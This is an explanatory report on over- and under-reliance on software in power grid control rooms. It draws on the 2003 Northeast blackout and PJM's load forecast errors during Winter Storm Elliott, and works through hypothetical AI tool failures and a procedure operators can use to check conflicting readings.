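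## How operators dismissed conflicting reports before the 2003 blackout

Grid operators discounted good evidence for more than an hour before the blackout of August 14, 2003, which affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. An alarm program that had stopped working misled them, and a second control room had trouble with its state estimator. AI was not involved, but the case is useful because the record is so complete. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from phone recordings, logs and fault recorders, and NERC (2004) published longer transcripts in its technical analysis.

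FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, and American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighbouring one. MISO was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, so it watched a wider area and was supposed to warn utilities of problems they might not see themselves. PJM had the same role for AEP.

### The alarm system that stopped at 14:14

FirstEnergy's last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then got stuck on one event, and new data piled up behind it. Nothing in the energy management system (EMS) warned the operators that the alarms had stopped. The Register (2004) reports that engineers took about eight weeks to find the bug, a race condition, which is an error that appears only when parts of a program run in an unlucky order.

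Most of the EMS still worked. It kept receiving breaker positions and line flows from the substations, and operators could have seen them by opening the right display. But FirstEnergy had no map board, the wall display of major lines and plants that many control rooms use for an overview, so its operators relied on alarms to know where to look.

At 14:27, the 345-kilovolt line between FirstEnergy's Star substation and AEP's South Canton substation touched a tree and tripped, meaning that its breakers opened automatically. The breakers then reclosed. AEP's control room got an alarm, and an AEP operator phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 to ask what had happened at the Star end. FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing. AEP repeated the time of the trip and said its own breakers had reclosed. At 14:51, FirstEnergy's staff discussed the call and were concerned that they had no sign of the trip, but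 they didn't pursue it. The Task Force concluded that the operator had dismissed AEP's information as inaccurate or irrelevant to FirstEnergy's system.

The obvious check, looking at the line's current state, would have misled the operators, because by 14:32 the breakers had closed again and the line was carrying power. It would have been better to check when the last alarm of any kind had arrived. NERC notes that scores of routine alarms would normally have printed in the 90 minutes or so before operators suspected a fault. If "scores" means at least 40, that is about one every two minutes, so 18 minutes without any was already odd. FirstEnergy could also have sent someone to Star to read the relays.

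AEP called FirstEnergy again at 15:19, after one of its technicians had confirmed at South Canton that the relay had operated. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed, and its operator replied that there had been no trouble alarms, so there was no problem. That reply led AEP, a minute later, to treat its own correct relay and fault-recorder data as a "fluke" and begin checking its equipment for a fault.

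Dismissing the first call was perhaps forgivable, since neighbouring utilities are sometimes wrong. Dismissing the second is much harder to excuse, because by then someone had inspected the equipment. One of FirstEnergy's own lines had also gone out of service at 15:05 and stayed out, which its operators would have seen if they had looked through their line displays.

There were also signs of computer trouble. Some remote terminals in substations failed from 14:20, and at 14:32 scheduling staff mentioned that their totals were not updating. After both servers involved had failed at 14:54, the paper charts of line flows and demand showed flat lines, although real demand always varies. Automatic pages alerted FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted a server by 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem. They didn't tell the operators about the failure or ask whether alarms were coming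 in. Asking the operators, who worked in the same building, would have exposed the fault about 35 minutes before anyone reported it.

### The calls after 15:30

Three 345-kV lines serving Cleveland and Akron touched trees, tripped and stayed out. Harding–Chamberlin tripped at 15:05 while carrying 44 percent of its rating, Hanna–Juniper at 15:32 while carrying 88 percent, and Star–South Canton at 15:41 while carrying 93 percent of its emergency rating. FirstEnergy's operators received no alarm for any of the three, but they received many phone calls.

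| Time and caller | What the caller reported | What FirstEnergy's screens showed | A check that would have settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 15:35, Mansfield and Perry power plants | Voltage spikes and relay activity | No alarms | Look through the line displays for 345-kV lines with no flow |
| 15:36, MISO | Star–Juniper would overload if Hanna–Juniper tripped | No alarm for either line | Look up the breakers on Hanna–Juniper, which had tripped four minutes earlier |
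| 15:45, tree-trimming crew | A tree had caused a fault on Eastlake–Juniper | Power flowing on Eastlake–Juniper | Ask exactly where the crew was, then check the other lines there |
| 15:45, AEP | Star–South Canton had tripped and stayed out | No alarm | Look up the breakers at Star, as the operator now did |
| 15:56, PJM | Sammis–Star was above its emergency limit | No confirmation of an overload | Compare both the flow and the limit with PJM's figures |

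None of the early callers could give a full diagnosis. A voltage spike at a nuclear plant doesn't show which line tripped, and at 15:41 a FirstEnergy operator guessed that the cause was in the local distribution network or was "somebody else's problem". Several calls from unrelated sources within minutes of each other should have counted for more than any single call, but the operators rarely told each other what they had heard. They kept separate handwritten logs, and the voltage operator sat across the hall from the transmission operators, so each could explain away one odd call without knowing about the others.

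The tree crew's report shows why it can be so tempting to discount a report that conflicts with the control room's readings. The crew saw the fault happen on the Hanna–Juniper line but named the nearby Eastlake–Juniper line instead. The operator saw power flowing on Eastlake–Juniper, and that reading was correct, so it contradicted a report that was wrong only about the line's name. People who see equipment fail can describe the failure well, but they may not know what the control room calls the equipment.

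The first sign that a FirstEnergy operator suspected the software came at 15:42, when one told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." There is no indication that he told his colleagues then. Associated Press reporter Hebert (2003) quotes a FirstEnergy technician telling MISO around this time, "We have no clue. Our computer is giving us fits, too." Distrusting the computer helped, but it didn't show anyone which lines were out. Even at 15:56, one operator thought AEP "must have lost some major stuff".

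PJM's warning about Sammis–Star was also complicated by differing emergency limits. FirstEnergy used 1,310 megavolt-amperes (roughly, megawatts) for the line, while PJM, MISO and AEP used 1,076. At a flow of 1,200, FirstEnergy's operators would have seen a line within its limit while operators at the other three saw an emergency. The flow measurements differed too. In a call that began at 15:55, the PJM operator quoted 1,378 from AEP's system, which was over both limits, and the MISO operator first found 1,109. Asking "Is it overloaded?" over the phone was therefore a poor way to check, whereas two operators who read out their flows and limits would have found both discrepancies in under a minute.

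### MISO and the line that was not in service

MISO could have seen what FirstEnergy had missed, but its state estimator was effectively out of action for most of the afternoon. At about 12:15, the estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch because its model still showed a line as in service after it had tripped. An analyst corrected this and had a good solution by 13:00. He had turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes while he looked for the problem, and he went to lunch without turning it back on.

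MISO discovered this at about 14:40. The estimator still would not solve because another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had tripped on a tree at 14:02. PJM oversaw that line, and its status did not feed automatically into MISO's model. The estimator therefore could not match the measured flows to a model that still showed the line in service.

At 15:09, a MISO engineer told the operator that the Stuart–Atlanta line seemed to be the problem. The operator said that the line was in service. The engineer spent the next 20 minutes trying to get the state estimator to solve with the line wrongly modeled as in service, until the operator phoned PJM at about 15:29. By 15:33, PJM had confirmed that the line was out. MISO corrected the model, the estimator solved, and contingency analysis gave results at 15:41.

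The operator may also have been relying on the absence of an outage report. MISO had checked a NERC database of equipment outages and found no entry for the Stuart–Atlanta line. But the line's owner had 24 hours to post an outage there, so the missing entry was little evidence of the line's status in the last hour. The call to PJM was the right check, and it took about four minutes. Running the model without the line would also have been a good test. If the solution then matched the measurements, that would have been strong evidence for the engineer's theory.

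A contingency analysis was ready about 12 minutes after the call to PJM. If the operator had phoned at 15:09, MISO might have had results by 15:21, showing that the loss of Hanna–Juniper would overload Star–Juniper. That warning would have been far more specific than anything FirstEnergy had heard so far. But it would have left only 11 minutes to change power flows before Hanna–Juniper tripped, and FirstEnergy's operators had just told AEP that they saw no problem.

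The failure of MISO's estimator to solve correctly indicated that something in the model was wrong, but the operator gave more weight to a belief about the line. MISO also regarded the estimator as unfinished, which made it easier to blame the program. In the terms used for AI tools, MISO's mistake was partly under-reliance, not simply too much trust in software.

MISO had also missed a more direct clue. Its SCADA system received the breaker operations when the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped at 15:05, but displayed them as changes to individual breakers, not as the loss of a line. Operators had to look up which line a breaker belonged to, and they didn't discover the trip until they reviewed the log that evening.

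PJM's operator handled one contradiction better because he questioned where his data came from. While he was talking to AEP, his display still showed power flowing on the Star–South Canton line, and he asked whether he was looking at estimated data. AEP's operator said that he probably was, and that the raw data showed the line open. The PJM operator accepted that his display was behind.

### The last chance to stop the cascade

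After the three 345-kV lines tripped, their power shifted to the 138-kV network, which was not built to carry so much. Sixteen 138-kV lines tripped in the half hour from 15:39. The Sammis–Star line, by then badly overloaded, tripped at 16:05:57, and operators could not stop the cascade that followed. Within about seven minutes, it had shut down more than 508 generating units and spread across much of the northeastern United States and Ontario. It cut off about 61,800 megawatts of demand.

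The Task Force found that shedding 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped could have averted the blackout. That is about 2.4 percent of the load the cascade eventually cut off. NERC puts the amount needed by about 15:46 at 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts. The Task Force's modelling suggests that shedding only 500 to 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 would have kept the line in service.

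FirstEnergy could not have shed so much load quickly even if its operators had understood everything at 15:46. It had no automatic scheme to shed load when voltage fell, few load breakers that operators could open remotely, and no procedure for cutting that much load in minutes. Its emergency plans were mainly for shortages of generation, when there is time to call people out to switch off groups of customers in rotation. Believing AEP at 14:32 or 15:19 would have helped much more than believing PJM at 15:56, because the operators would still have had other options, or at least time to discover that they could not shed load quickly.

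### Trees, missing procedures and poor tools

Overgrown trees contributed to the blackout along with misplaced trust. All three 345-kV lines tripped while carrying no more than their emergency ratings, because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. Operators would still have been losing lines even if they had believed every caller. According to NERC, the chance of those lines tripping at random within 30 minutes, in calm weather and with the trees properly cleared, was extremely small.

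NERC identified nine direct causes and judged that the absence of any one could have prevented the blackout. One was the trees, and five concerned FirstEnergy's awareness of its own grid: nothing detected the alarm failure, the computer staff did not report it, they did not test the alarms after restarting the server, operators had no overview display, and nobody ran contingency analysis regularly. The other three were MISO's use of outdated information, the line data missing from its estimator, and the lack of a procedure for MISO and PJM to handle problems near their boundary.

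Misplaced trust is not among the listed failures, but NERC called the operators "complicit" for not noticing that the alarms had stopped, and judged that they would have been more receptive to callers if they had known. Trust in the alarms therefore contributed to the damage from those failures. The easiest remedy was to tell the operators that the alarms had stopped working. Asking them to be more sceptical in general would probably have helped less.

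The Task Force also counts as a cause FirstEnergy's failure to understand how close its system was to voltage problems, but NERC calls this a serious deficiency that did not start the blackout.

GE Energy (2004), which supplied the alarm software, objected to claims that its program was the cause and said operators had access to accurate information. Operators did have accurate breaker positions, but they would have had to scan many displays continuously to replace the alarms, and they didn't know they needed to. Hebert reports that FirstEnergy's chairman blamed thousands of separate incidents across a wide region. NERC's simulations are evidence against that explanation. They covered more than 800 possible failures on the grid as it stood at 15:05, just before Harding–Chamberlin tripped, and none would have pushed a line or voltage outside its limits.

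FirstEnergy's alarms had also failed before, and one operator told investigators he wasn't surprised that they had failed again. In the life-support experiments, students who had seen one early failure checked more carefully afterwards. Experience of earlier failures did not protect FirstEnergy, possibly because the program had never locked up in this way before. Operators can also know that a tool sometimes fails without suspecting that it has failed now.

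The same operators relied too little on another tool. FirstEnergy's contingency analysis was probably working that afternoon, but nobody consulted it. Its automatic version had given trouble since 1995, so operators ran it by hand when needed, which meant someone had to suspect a problem first. The investigators could not establish whether its data was up to date, but if it was, a run after 15:05 would have shown that FirstEnergy had to act.

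### How far the comparison with AI goes

The closest parallel with AI tools is that operators took a lack of alarms to mean the grid was fine. An empty alarm list looks the same whether the grid is fine or nothing is monitoring it. An AI tool that filters alarms or screens maintenance requests creates the same ambiguity, and it can miss something important even while running normally.

FirstEnergy's alarm program had stopped working, and a simple test can catch that kind of failure by sending the program an artificial event every minute and sounding a separate warning if no alarm comes out. But an AI model that is working but wrong would pass that test. Its display would refresh on time with plausible numbers, so operators would not see the missing updates that, together with the phone calls, finally made one of FirstEnergy's operators suspect the computers.

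MISO's problem is closer to the AI case because its estimator was running but had incorrect information about the grid. But the estimator compares its model with measurements, and a large mismatch kept it from producing a solution. Many machine-learning models will produce a forecast or recommendation from any input in the right format. With such a model, MISO's engineer might have had an answer at 15:09 and no reason to ask about the Stuart–Atlanta line.

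An operator can check a wrong number against a meter, which they can't do with a missing alarm, but how well they use the comparison depends on how well they know the grid. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) lists over-reliance and deskilling among the most damaging pitfalls for control rooms, and notes that operators currently have deep knowledge of their own areas. That knowledge was patchy in 2003. PJM's operator told AEP that he hadn't yet had a chance to get up and see where Stuart–Atlanta was, and he had to ask what blue highlighting on his screen meant. If AI tools leave operators with less practice at reading the grid, they will find it harder to judge a phone call like AEP's.

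There is no comparable record of an AI failure, partly because AI decision support in transmission control rooms is still at an early stage, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) notes. The 2003 record also has a selection bias. Investigators reviewed these calls because a blackout followed, and nobody collects the calls that operators correctly dismiss on ordinary days.

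## Where an AI tool and other evidence can disagree during a shift

Demand forecasting has the best-documented failures of any use of machine learning in control rooms, because operators have relied on it for years and anyone can later compare a forecast with actual demand. Most other AI tools are still on trial, so examples of their failures have to be hypothetical. But those examples follow from how each tool gets its data, so it is fairly easy to work out what evidence would contradict the tool and why an operator might disregard that evidence.

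### PJM's load forecasts during Winter Storm Elliott

On December 23, 2022, an Arctic front crossed the region that PJM serves. Demand peaked that evening at 136,010 megawatts, 9,042 more than PJM had forecast. The next day's peak was 131,113 megawatts, 9,390 more than forecast. Both forecasts were about 7 percent too low.

PJM usually did much better. Chen (2023), in *System Operations Report*, gives an average error of 2.20 percent at the daily peak for that December. Without the two storm days, it would have been about 1.9 percent, so two very bad forecasts barely show in the monthly average. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for energy regulators, told S&P Global (2023) that "what matters is not the mean but the misses".

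Machine learning produced the forecasts, and staff corrected them. PJM (2023) describes its hourly load forecast as one of its first applications of machine learning. It uses neural networks, which learn from past data how demand varies with the weather and the calendar, and other programs that look for similar days in the past. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), the models had learned from data from mid-2019 to mid-2022. Software combined their forecasts in a weighted average, which it updated every hour.

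Support staff then looked at the weather, the latest errors and the known biases of each model, and agreed on adjustments with the dispatchers. For holidays, they started at least two days ahead, because the models do worse when schools and businesses close. On December 22, staff and dispatchers raised the next day's peak forecast from 124,600 to about 127,000 megawatts, which removed only about a fifth of the error.

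The first live evidence on December 23 was misleading. Demand early that morning was below the forecast. PJM's forecasting team, which was preparing the next day's forecast, attributed this to the holiday and expected the effect to last. PJM's final peak forecast for December 24 was about 2,300 megawatts lower than the preliminary one from the day before. The team had good reason to think so, because PJM's past holiday forecasts had tended to be too high and it had changed its methods to correct for that. But much of the cold had yet to arrive. Temperatures in some areas fell by 29 degrees Fahrenheit in 12 hours, and demand climbed all day.

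In a presentation critical of PJM, *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*, Sotkiewicz (2023) shows how the forecasts for the two peaks changed. All figures in the table are in megawatts.

| Time of forecast | For 18:00 on December 23 | For 08:00 on December 24 |
|---|---|---|
| December 23, 05:45 | 125,475 | 119,745 |
| December 23, 11:45 | 125,475 | 119,837 |
| December 23, 17:45 | 130,409 | 120,177 |
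| December 23, 23:45 | | 126,155 |
| December 24, 05:45 | | 129,244 |
| Actual demand | 136,199 | 131,041 |

At 17:45 on December 23, demand had already roughly reached the forecast for the coming peak and was still rising. The forecast for the next morning had risen by only 340 megawatts since 11:45, although the cold was going to last. It then rose by about 6,000 megawatts before midnight. The evening's demand was strong evidence about the next morning's, but the forecast took hours to reflect it.

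Sotkiewicz argues that PJM should have paid attention to the weather instead of the calendar. In similar cold on January 30, 2014, demand had peaked at 136,437 megawatts, almost exactly its level in the storm. The price of natural gas at one trading point in PJM's region also rose from $6.27 to $32.63 between the December 21 and December 22 sessions. Both clues were available the day before the storm, and neither depended on PJM's models. They look clearer in hindsight, though. Gas prices also rise because homes need heating and pipelines are full, and January 30, 2014 was an ordinary working Thursday.

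The forecast error was also a smaller problem for PJM than power plant outages. For December 23, PJM had planned on about 158,000 megawatts of operating capacity, which was 31,000 more than the forecast peak. The forecast error used up about 9,000 megawatts of that margin, and outages used up about 19,600 more as they grew from 13,400 megawatts in the hour ending at 05:00 to 33,000 in the hour ending at 18:00. Plant owners reported 92 percent of the forced outages with less than an hour's notice or after the fact, so the data on which plants could run misled dispatchers more than the load forecast did.

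By the evening, it was too late for PJM to use some of its resources. About 3,000 megawatts of plants would have taken too long to start, and customers who had agreed to cut demand at two hours' notice would have responded only after the peak. At 17:30, PJM ordered plants to their emergency maximum, which produced about 2,300 megawatts, and called on customers who had agreed to cut demand at 30 or 60 minutes' notice. It expected these customers to cut 4,336 megawatts, but they cut only about 1,100. PJM did not shed load on either day, although its neighbours to the south did.

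Winter Storm Elliott is a documented failure of machine-learning forecasts, but it isn't a clear case of over-reliance, because PJM's staff had raised the forecast themselves and planned a large reserve. On the morning of December 23, they mistakenly explained live data with a pattern from recent holidays, and the models had been trained on much the same holidays. A human check on a forecast is less independent than it seems if the staff rely on the same past events that the model was trained on.

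### Why learned models fail in unfamiliar conditions

A forecasting model is fairly reliable when its training data contains many days like the one ahead. When it contains none, the forecast depends on how the model extrapolates, which nobody has tested. PJM's three years of data contained only three Christmases, two of them during the pandemic, and no cold as severe as Winter Storm Elliott's.

PJM lists holidays, drastic weather changes and extreme temperatures as separate conditions that suit different models, and December 23 had all three. A model can have good data on how cold raises demand and how holidays lower it, but none on what happens when they coincide. The holiday effect might shrink in severe cold, for example, because closed offices still need heating to keep their pipes from freezing and people stay at home with the heat on.

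Some kinds of model can't extrapolate. A random forest forecasts by averaging the outcomes of similar past cases, so it can never forecast a value above the highest one in its training data. It is one of the seven kinds of model that ERCOT averages to forecast battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers. Most of the other six are also normally built from decision trees and share much of this limitation. Averaging does little to remove an error that the models make in the same direction.

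Several grid operators can also make the same error on the same day. S&P Global reported that during the storm, the Southwest Power Pool's peak forecasts were off by 9 percent and MISO's by 5.5 percent. MISO found no December day in its historical data with temperatures close to those expected. ISO New England forecast its peak almost exactly. Its region uses less electric heating, and its weather may have been closer to normal, so its models had more relevant history. Software from one supplier, Itron, forecasts about 65 percent of peak demand across the nine North American grid operators. A control room operator who phones a neighbouring grid and hears a similar forecast may therefore learn very little, and a neighbour with the same error will have no power to spare.

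ERCOT's forecast failed in the same storm for a different reason. An upgrade to its Itron software went live on December 6 and counted the effect of holidays twice. ERCOT's staff noticed this in the days before the storm and used other forecasts instead. Switching may have made the forecast worse, because their backup system could use only one weather provider, and an ERCOT forecaster later said the backup's errors were larger than Itron's would have been. Demand on December 22 peaked at 73,658 megawatts, while the forecast made the day before was 67,775. Itron denies that its software was at fault and says ERCOT hadn't had the chance to test the upgrade thoroughly.

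Forecasts can also be too high in severe cold. Enverus reports that PJM's day-ahead forecasts in late January 2026 were consistently well above actual demand. Enverus has its own load forecast and therefore a commercial interest in the comparison, but the direction of the error is plausible, since forecasters who have once underestimated demand have a reason to forecast high. An operator who learned from Elliott to add several thousand megawatts to any cold-weather forecast might have made this error worse.

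### A forecast error in megawatts and minutes

A smaller, hypothetical grid shows how quickly an operator can run out of options. Demand is forecast to peak at 20,000 megawatts at 18:00. The largest power plant produces 900 megawatts, so the operator holds that much fast reserve in case it fails, and has another 500 megawatts of spare capacity. Forecasts are usually within 2 percent of actual demand. On this day, a cold front arrives early and demand will reach 21,400 megawatts, which would use up the spare capacity and all of the reserve.

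The operator can restore the reserve in four ways. The operator can start an 800-megawatt plant, which takes four hours. Some customers have agreed to cut 600 megawatts of demand at two hours' notice. Gas turbines can supply 500 megawatts after 30 minutes, and the operator can cut 300 megawatts of exports almost at once. The table shows how many of these megawatts could still arrive by 18:00 if the operator acted at each hour.

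| Time | Forecast demand | Actual demand | Gap | Help still available by 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | 17,000 | 17,050 | 50 | 2,200 |
| 14:00 | 17,200 | 17,500 | 300 | 2,200 |
| 15:00 | 17,800 | 18,400 | 600 | 1,400 |
| 16:00 | 18,700 | 19,600 | 900 | 1,400 |
| 17:00 | 19,500 | 20,650 | 1,150 | 800 |
| 18:00 | 20,000 | 21,400 | 1,400 | 300 |

The gap at 14:00 is still within the usual 2 percent, and few operators would start a large plant because of it. By 15:00 the gap is clearly abnormal, but it is too late to start that plant. The operator now has until 16:00 to call on the customers, which leaves one hour to accept that the forecast is wrong. An operator who waits until 17:00 can still recover 800 of the 900 megawatts of reserve, but by 18:00 can recover only 300 immediately. If the largest plant then fails, the operator will have to cut off customers using about 600 megawatts.

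At 15:00, the forecast error is 600 megawatts, but its growth rate matters more than its size. It has been growing by 250 to 300 megawatts an hour, and at that rate it will be between 1,350 and 1,500 megawatts by 18:00. An operator who made the obvious correction, adding the current 600 megawatts to the rest of the forecast, would expect to be only 100 megawatts short at 18:00, which the gas turbines could easily cover.

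Some forecasts can make that growth harder to see. PJM has a separate forecast, in five-minute steps for the next six hours, that draws a smooth curve from recent measured demand to the hourly forecast. This is sensible for dispatching plants over the next few minutes. But because the curve starts from actual demand, it looks right when the operator checks it, even if the hourly forecast it joins is thousands of megawatts too low.

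An operator could reasonably put off acting at 15:00. Calling on customers costs money, and they may respond less willingly next time if the call proves unnecessary. PJM's experience on the morning of December 23 also shows that an early gap can have the wrong sign.

### Solar and wind forecasts

The operator can compare a metered solar farm's output directly with the forecast. Control rooms usually have no live readings from small rooftop panels, as in Great Britain, so a shortfall in sunshine shows up as extra demand on the grid. The operator can see that demand is higher than forecast but can't tell from that number whether clouds have reduced rooftop output or customers are using more electricity. PJM lists small rooftop panels among the causes of its load forecast errors.

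On a hypothetical foggy morning, an AI tool forecasts that the fog will clear by 10:00 and that rooftop panels will produce 6,000 megawatts at noon. At 10:30, demand is 1,500 megawatts above forecast and staff at two solar farms say they are still in thick fog. The operator may well wait, because the tool was right on the last ten foggy mornings, two farms are a small sample of a large region, and fog usually clears. But if the fog stays and the panels produce only 2,500 megawatts at noon, the operator will have to find 3,500 megawatts from plants that should have started earlier. If the operator starts those plants and the sun comes out at 11:00, some fuel will be wasted and the operator may have to switch off some solar farms.

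Turbines produce more power as the wind rises, until it reaches a speed (often around 25 metres a second) at which they shut down to protect themselves. In a storm, a small error in the forecast wind speed can therefore mean the difference between full output and none. PJM monitors both high-wind shutdowns and ice on turbine blades.

Suppose a tool forecasts that wind output will rise from 2,000 to 2,400 megawatts as a storm arrives, but live output falls to 1,200 in 20 minutes. The operator might assume that a data link has failed or that someone has told the wind farms to reduce output, since stronger wind normally means more power. Meanwhile, the grid is losing 40 megawatts a minute, and more turbines may shut down as the storm moves across the region.

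### Congestion advice based on an outdated network

A tool that advises on overloaded lines needs accurate data on which lines are in service. In a hypothetical case, three identical lines carry 1,500 megawatts between them, and each can carry 900 in an emergency. At 13:05, a crew opens one of them for an urgent repair. The data link from the line's substation has failed, so the network model still shows the line in service, and the line's meter reading is stuck at 500 megawatts.

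At 13:20, another part of the grid is overloaded, and the tool recommends moving 300 megawatts onto these lines. It calculates that each of the three lines would carry 600 megawatts, and that if one failed, the other two would carry 900 each, just within the limit. But only two lines are in service, so they would carry 900 each straight away. If either failed, the other would have to carry 1,800 megawatts, twice its limit. It would soon trip too, shifting the power to other lines that may not be able to carry it.

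Two pieces of evidence contradict the tool before the operator acts. The meters on the two working lines read 750 megawatts, where the tool's model implies 500, and the crew has phoned to say that the third line is open. The operator can easily explain the meter readings away. The third meter agrees with the tool, so the operator may think the other two could be reading high, when in fact the third has failed. The call may have gone to a colleague at another desk, or the operator may think it was about work planned for later.

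A tool that simulates its own advice before displaying it can make an error in its network model harder to notice, because the screen may show that the recommendation passed a security check that used the same wrong model. A learned tool may also produce a recommendation despite such an error, whereas MISO's state estimator failed to solve in 2003, which at least gave operators a sign that something was wrong.

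The tool can also be out of date even when its live data is correct. If it learned from simulations of last year's grid, it may misjudge the effect of a new line or a large data centre. ERCOT notes that power system models need continuous tuning because the grid changes, sometimes very quickly.

### Alarm filters that hide the alarm that matters

An AI alarm filter might learn from past records which alarms operators acted on and which they ignored. In one hypothetical case, a loose contact has set off a transformer's cooling alarm dozens of times, and the filter has learned from operators' responses to treat it as unimportant. During a storm, the cooling fans actually stop while the transformer is carrying 95 percent of its rating, and the filter places the alarm in a collapsed group of 40 low-priority messages.

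The transformer's rising oil temperature contradicts the filter, but the reading is on a display that nobody has a reason to open. The operator is dealing with all 12 alarms on a short list, so the situation seems under control. Eventually the transformer overheats. It may trip, which shifts its load to neighbouring transformers during a storm, or suffer damage that takes months to repair.

This is an omission error, and the operator's earlier dismissals helped cause it. Dismissing a nuisance alarm is harmless while a person still sees it each time and can notice that something is different, but once a filter learns from those dismissals to suppress the alarm, nobody sees it.

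Even a very good alarm filter is likely to hide something important in a big alarm storm. Suppose that 2,000 alarms arrive, 20 of them matter, and the filter has a 95 percent chance of keeping each of those 20. If its errors are independent, the chance that it hides at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent.

Turning the alarm filter off could easily be worse than leaving it on. Reading 2,000 alarms at three seconds each would take 100 minutes, and an operator who tried it would probably miss more than one alarm. An operator can sensibly use the filter's short list to decide what to do first, as long as they don't take it as proof that nothing else is wrong.

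### A "secure" result while voltage is falling

Conventional software checks whether the grid would stay stable after a fault by simulating the seconds that follow in detail. This is slow, so engineers have developed models that learn from thousands of these simulations and then classify the grid's present state almost instantly. The speed would be useful. ERCOT says a related calculation, which finds the cheapest secure way to run the grid, takes so long that it has to limit what it studies in real time, and that machine learning may help.

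Suppose such a model shows the grid as "secure" with 98 percent confidence, but contingency analysis shows that losing one line would pull the voltage at a 345-kilovolt substation below its limit. The measured voltage there has also fallen from 348 to 331 kilovolts in the past 30 minutes. At that rate, it will reach a limit of 5 percent below nominal in about six minutes.

The operator may dismiss the contingency result because the two programs test different things. Contingency analysis usually calculates where flows and voltages would settle after a failure, while the learned model predicts whether the grid would survive the first few seconds, so they can disagree without either being wrong. But this difference can't explain the falling voltage, which is already being measured on the grid. If the operator waits, voltage could collapse across the area, and in the last few minutes before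 a collapse, shedding load may be the only remedy fast enough to prevent it.

The 98 percent is also less reassuring than it looks, because a model typically computes its confidence from patterns in its training data and can be highly confident about a state unlike anything in that data. Overall accuracy can mislead too. If 100 of 10,000 test cases are insecure, a model that labels every case "secure" is 99 percent accurate but misses every insecure case. The share of insecure cases that the model catches is a more useful figure.

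Conversely, the learned model may show "insecure" when contingency analysis finds no overloads or low voltages. The usual contingency analysis doesn't detect instability in the first seconds after a fault, which can occur even if all the grid's flows and voltages would be acceptable afterwards. The operator may still be tempted to trust contingency analysis because it is the familiar program.

### A summary with last month's cause

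Language-model assistants usually search a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question, then write an answer from what they find. This works well for procedures, which change slowly, but less well for an event that happened five minutes ago and may have only two lines in a log.

In a hypothetical example, a line trips at 14:10 on a clear afternoon, and an operator asks an assistant why. A month earlier, lightning tripped the same line, and an engineer wrote a three-page report about it. That report matches the question much better than today's log entry, so the assistant answers that lightning caused the trip, that inspectors found no damage, and that the operator can put the line back in service. The answer names the right line and cites a real document.

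The clear sky contradicts the tool's answer that lightning tripped the line, and so does the date on the report. The relay data would probably contradict it too, because relays can estimate how far along the line a fault is, and today's fault is 20 kilometres from last month's. The operator may overlook this evidence because the answer is fluent and specific, and because lightning often trips this line. They may also assume the lightning was out of sight. If the real cause is a crane touching the line, putting the line back in service could kill someone. Even if nobody is hurt, the line would trip again, and the fault could damage equipment.

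This error is harder to notice than an invented answer because nearly everything in it is true. ERCOT lists other weaknesses of language models, such as that they are not adapted to physical principles and can process only a limited amount of text at once, and concludes that these make them less reliable in critical applications. It still sees them as promising for real-time support, including advice on load shedding, where an answer based on the wrong event would be very harmful.

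### The public record of AI-related incidents

As of early December 2026, no public investigation is known to have blamed a grid disturbance on operators trusting an AI tool. The documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve other problems, such as PJM's high forecasts in January 2026 and the bad input data behind ERCOT's pricing errors. Warnings from NERC and from state auditors in New York are about what could happen. The auditors examined how utilities use AI and cited a risk in "growing dependency" on it, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

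The lack of known incidents is only weak evidence that operators use these tools well. Apart from forecasting tools, few AI tools have had the chance to cause a disturbance. Near misses rarely become public, and Wilden reported that AI systems' actions are poorly recorded, which would hamper any investigation.

An investigation could also mislabel over-reliance as another problem. PJM attributed its forecast errors during Elliott to extreme weather and the holiday. That is a good explanation of why the models were wrong, but it doesn't explain why the forecast for the next morning hardly changed on the afternoon of December 23, while demand was climbing towards a peak far above that day's forecast.

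## Checking a contradiction and choosing what to do

An operator whose AI tool and meter disagree often has to act before finding out which is right. If redispatch takes 20 of the 30 minutes that NERC allows to correct a violation of the most important limits, a debate about the meter can easily use up the other 10. A fixed procedure saves time. It also makes a reading harder to dismiss, because the operator first has to go through several steps that might prove it right.

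The steps below mostly adapt how control rooms already handle failed programs and doubtful data. No known trial has tested the whole sequence with an AI tool.

1. Say aloud that two sources disagree, and give the equipment, both values, the limit and the time. FirstEnergy's operators rarely did this in 2003.
2. Check the age and quality flag of each value, including the data that went into the AI tool.
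3. Ask whether the sources share a meter, a model or a data link.
4. Apply a physical check, such as whether the power entering a substation equals the power leaving it.
5. Get a third source, by phoning someone who can see the equipment or by reading the meter at the far end of the line.
6. Choose an action that is safe whichever source is right, and keep to it while the question is open.
7. Escalate to the shift supervisor and the support engineer at a set time, even if an answer seems close.
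8. Log both values, the checks and the decision, and add later which source was right.

The first four steps need only the people and screens in the room, and probably take two or three minutes. The order can change. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2007* (2025), which sets out the steps for its transmission desk, leaves the sequence to the operator. If a line may already be above its emergency rating, the operator should start the safe action first and do the checks while carrying it out.

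### A line at 610 or 760 megawatts

Suppose a power line has a limit of 700 megawatts. An AI tool estimates the flow on the line at 610 megawatts, but the line's meter reads 760. The line is 90 megawatts under its limit if the tool is right, and 60 megawatts over if the meter is right.

The operator can check the doubtful meter against others at the same substation. Two other lines bring in 480 and 430 megawatts, and 150 megawatts leaves to supply local customers. Almost all the remaining power has to leave on the line the doubtful meter measures, so that line should be carrying about 480 + 430 − 150 = 760 megawatts, which matches the meter's reading.

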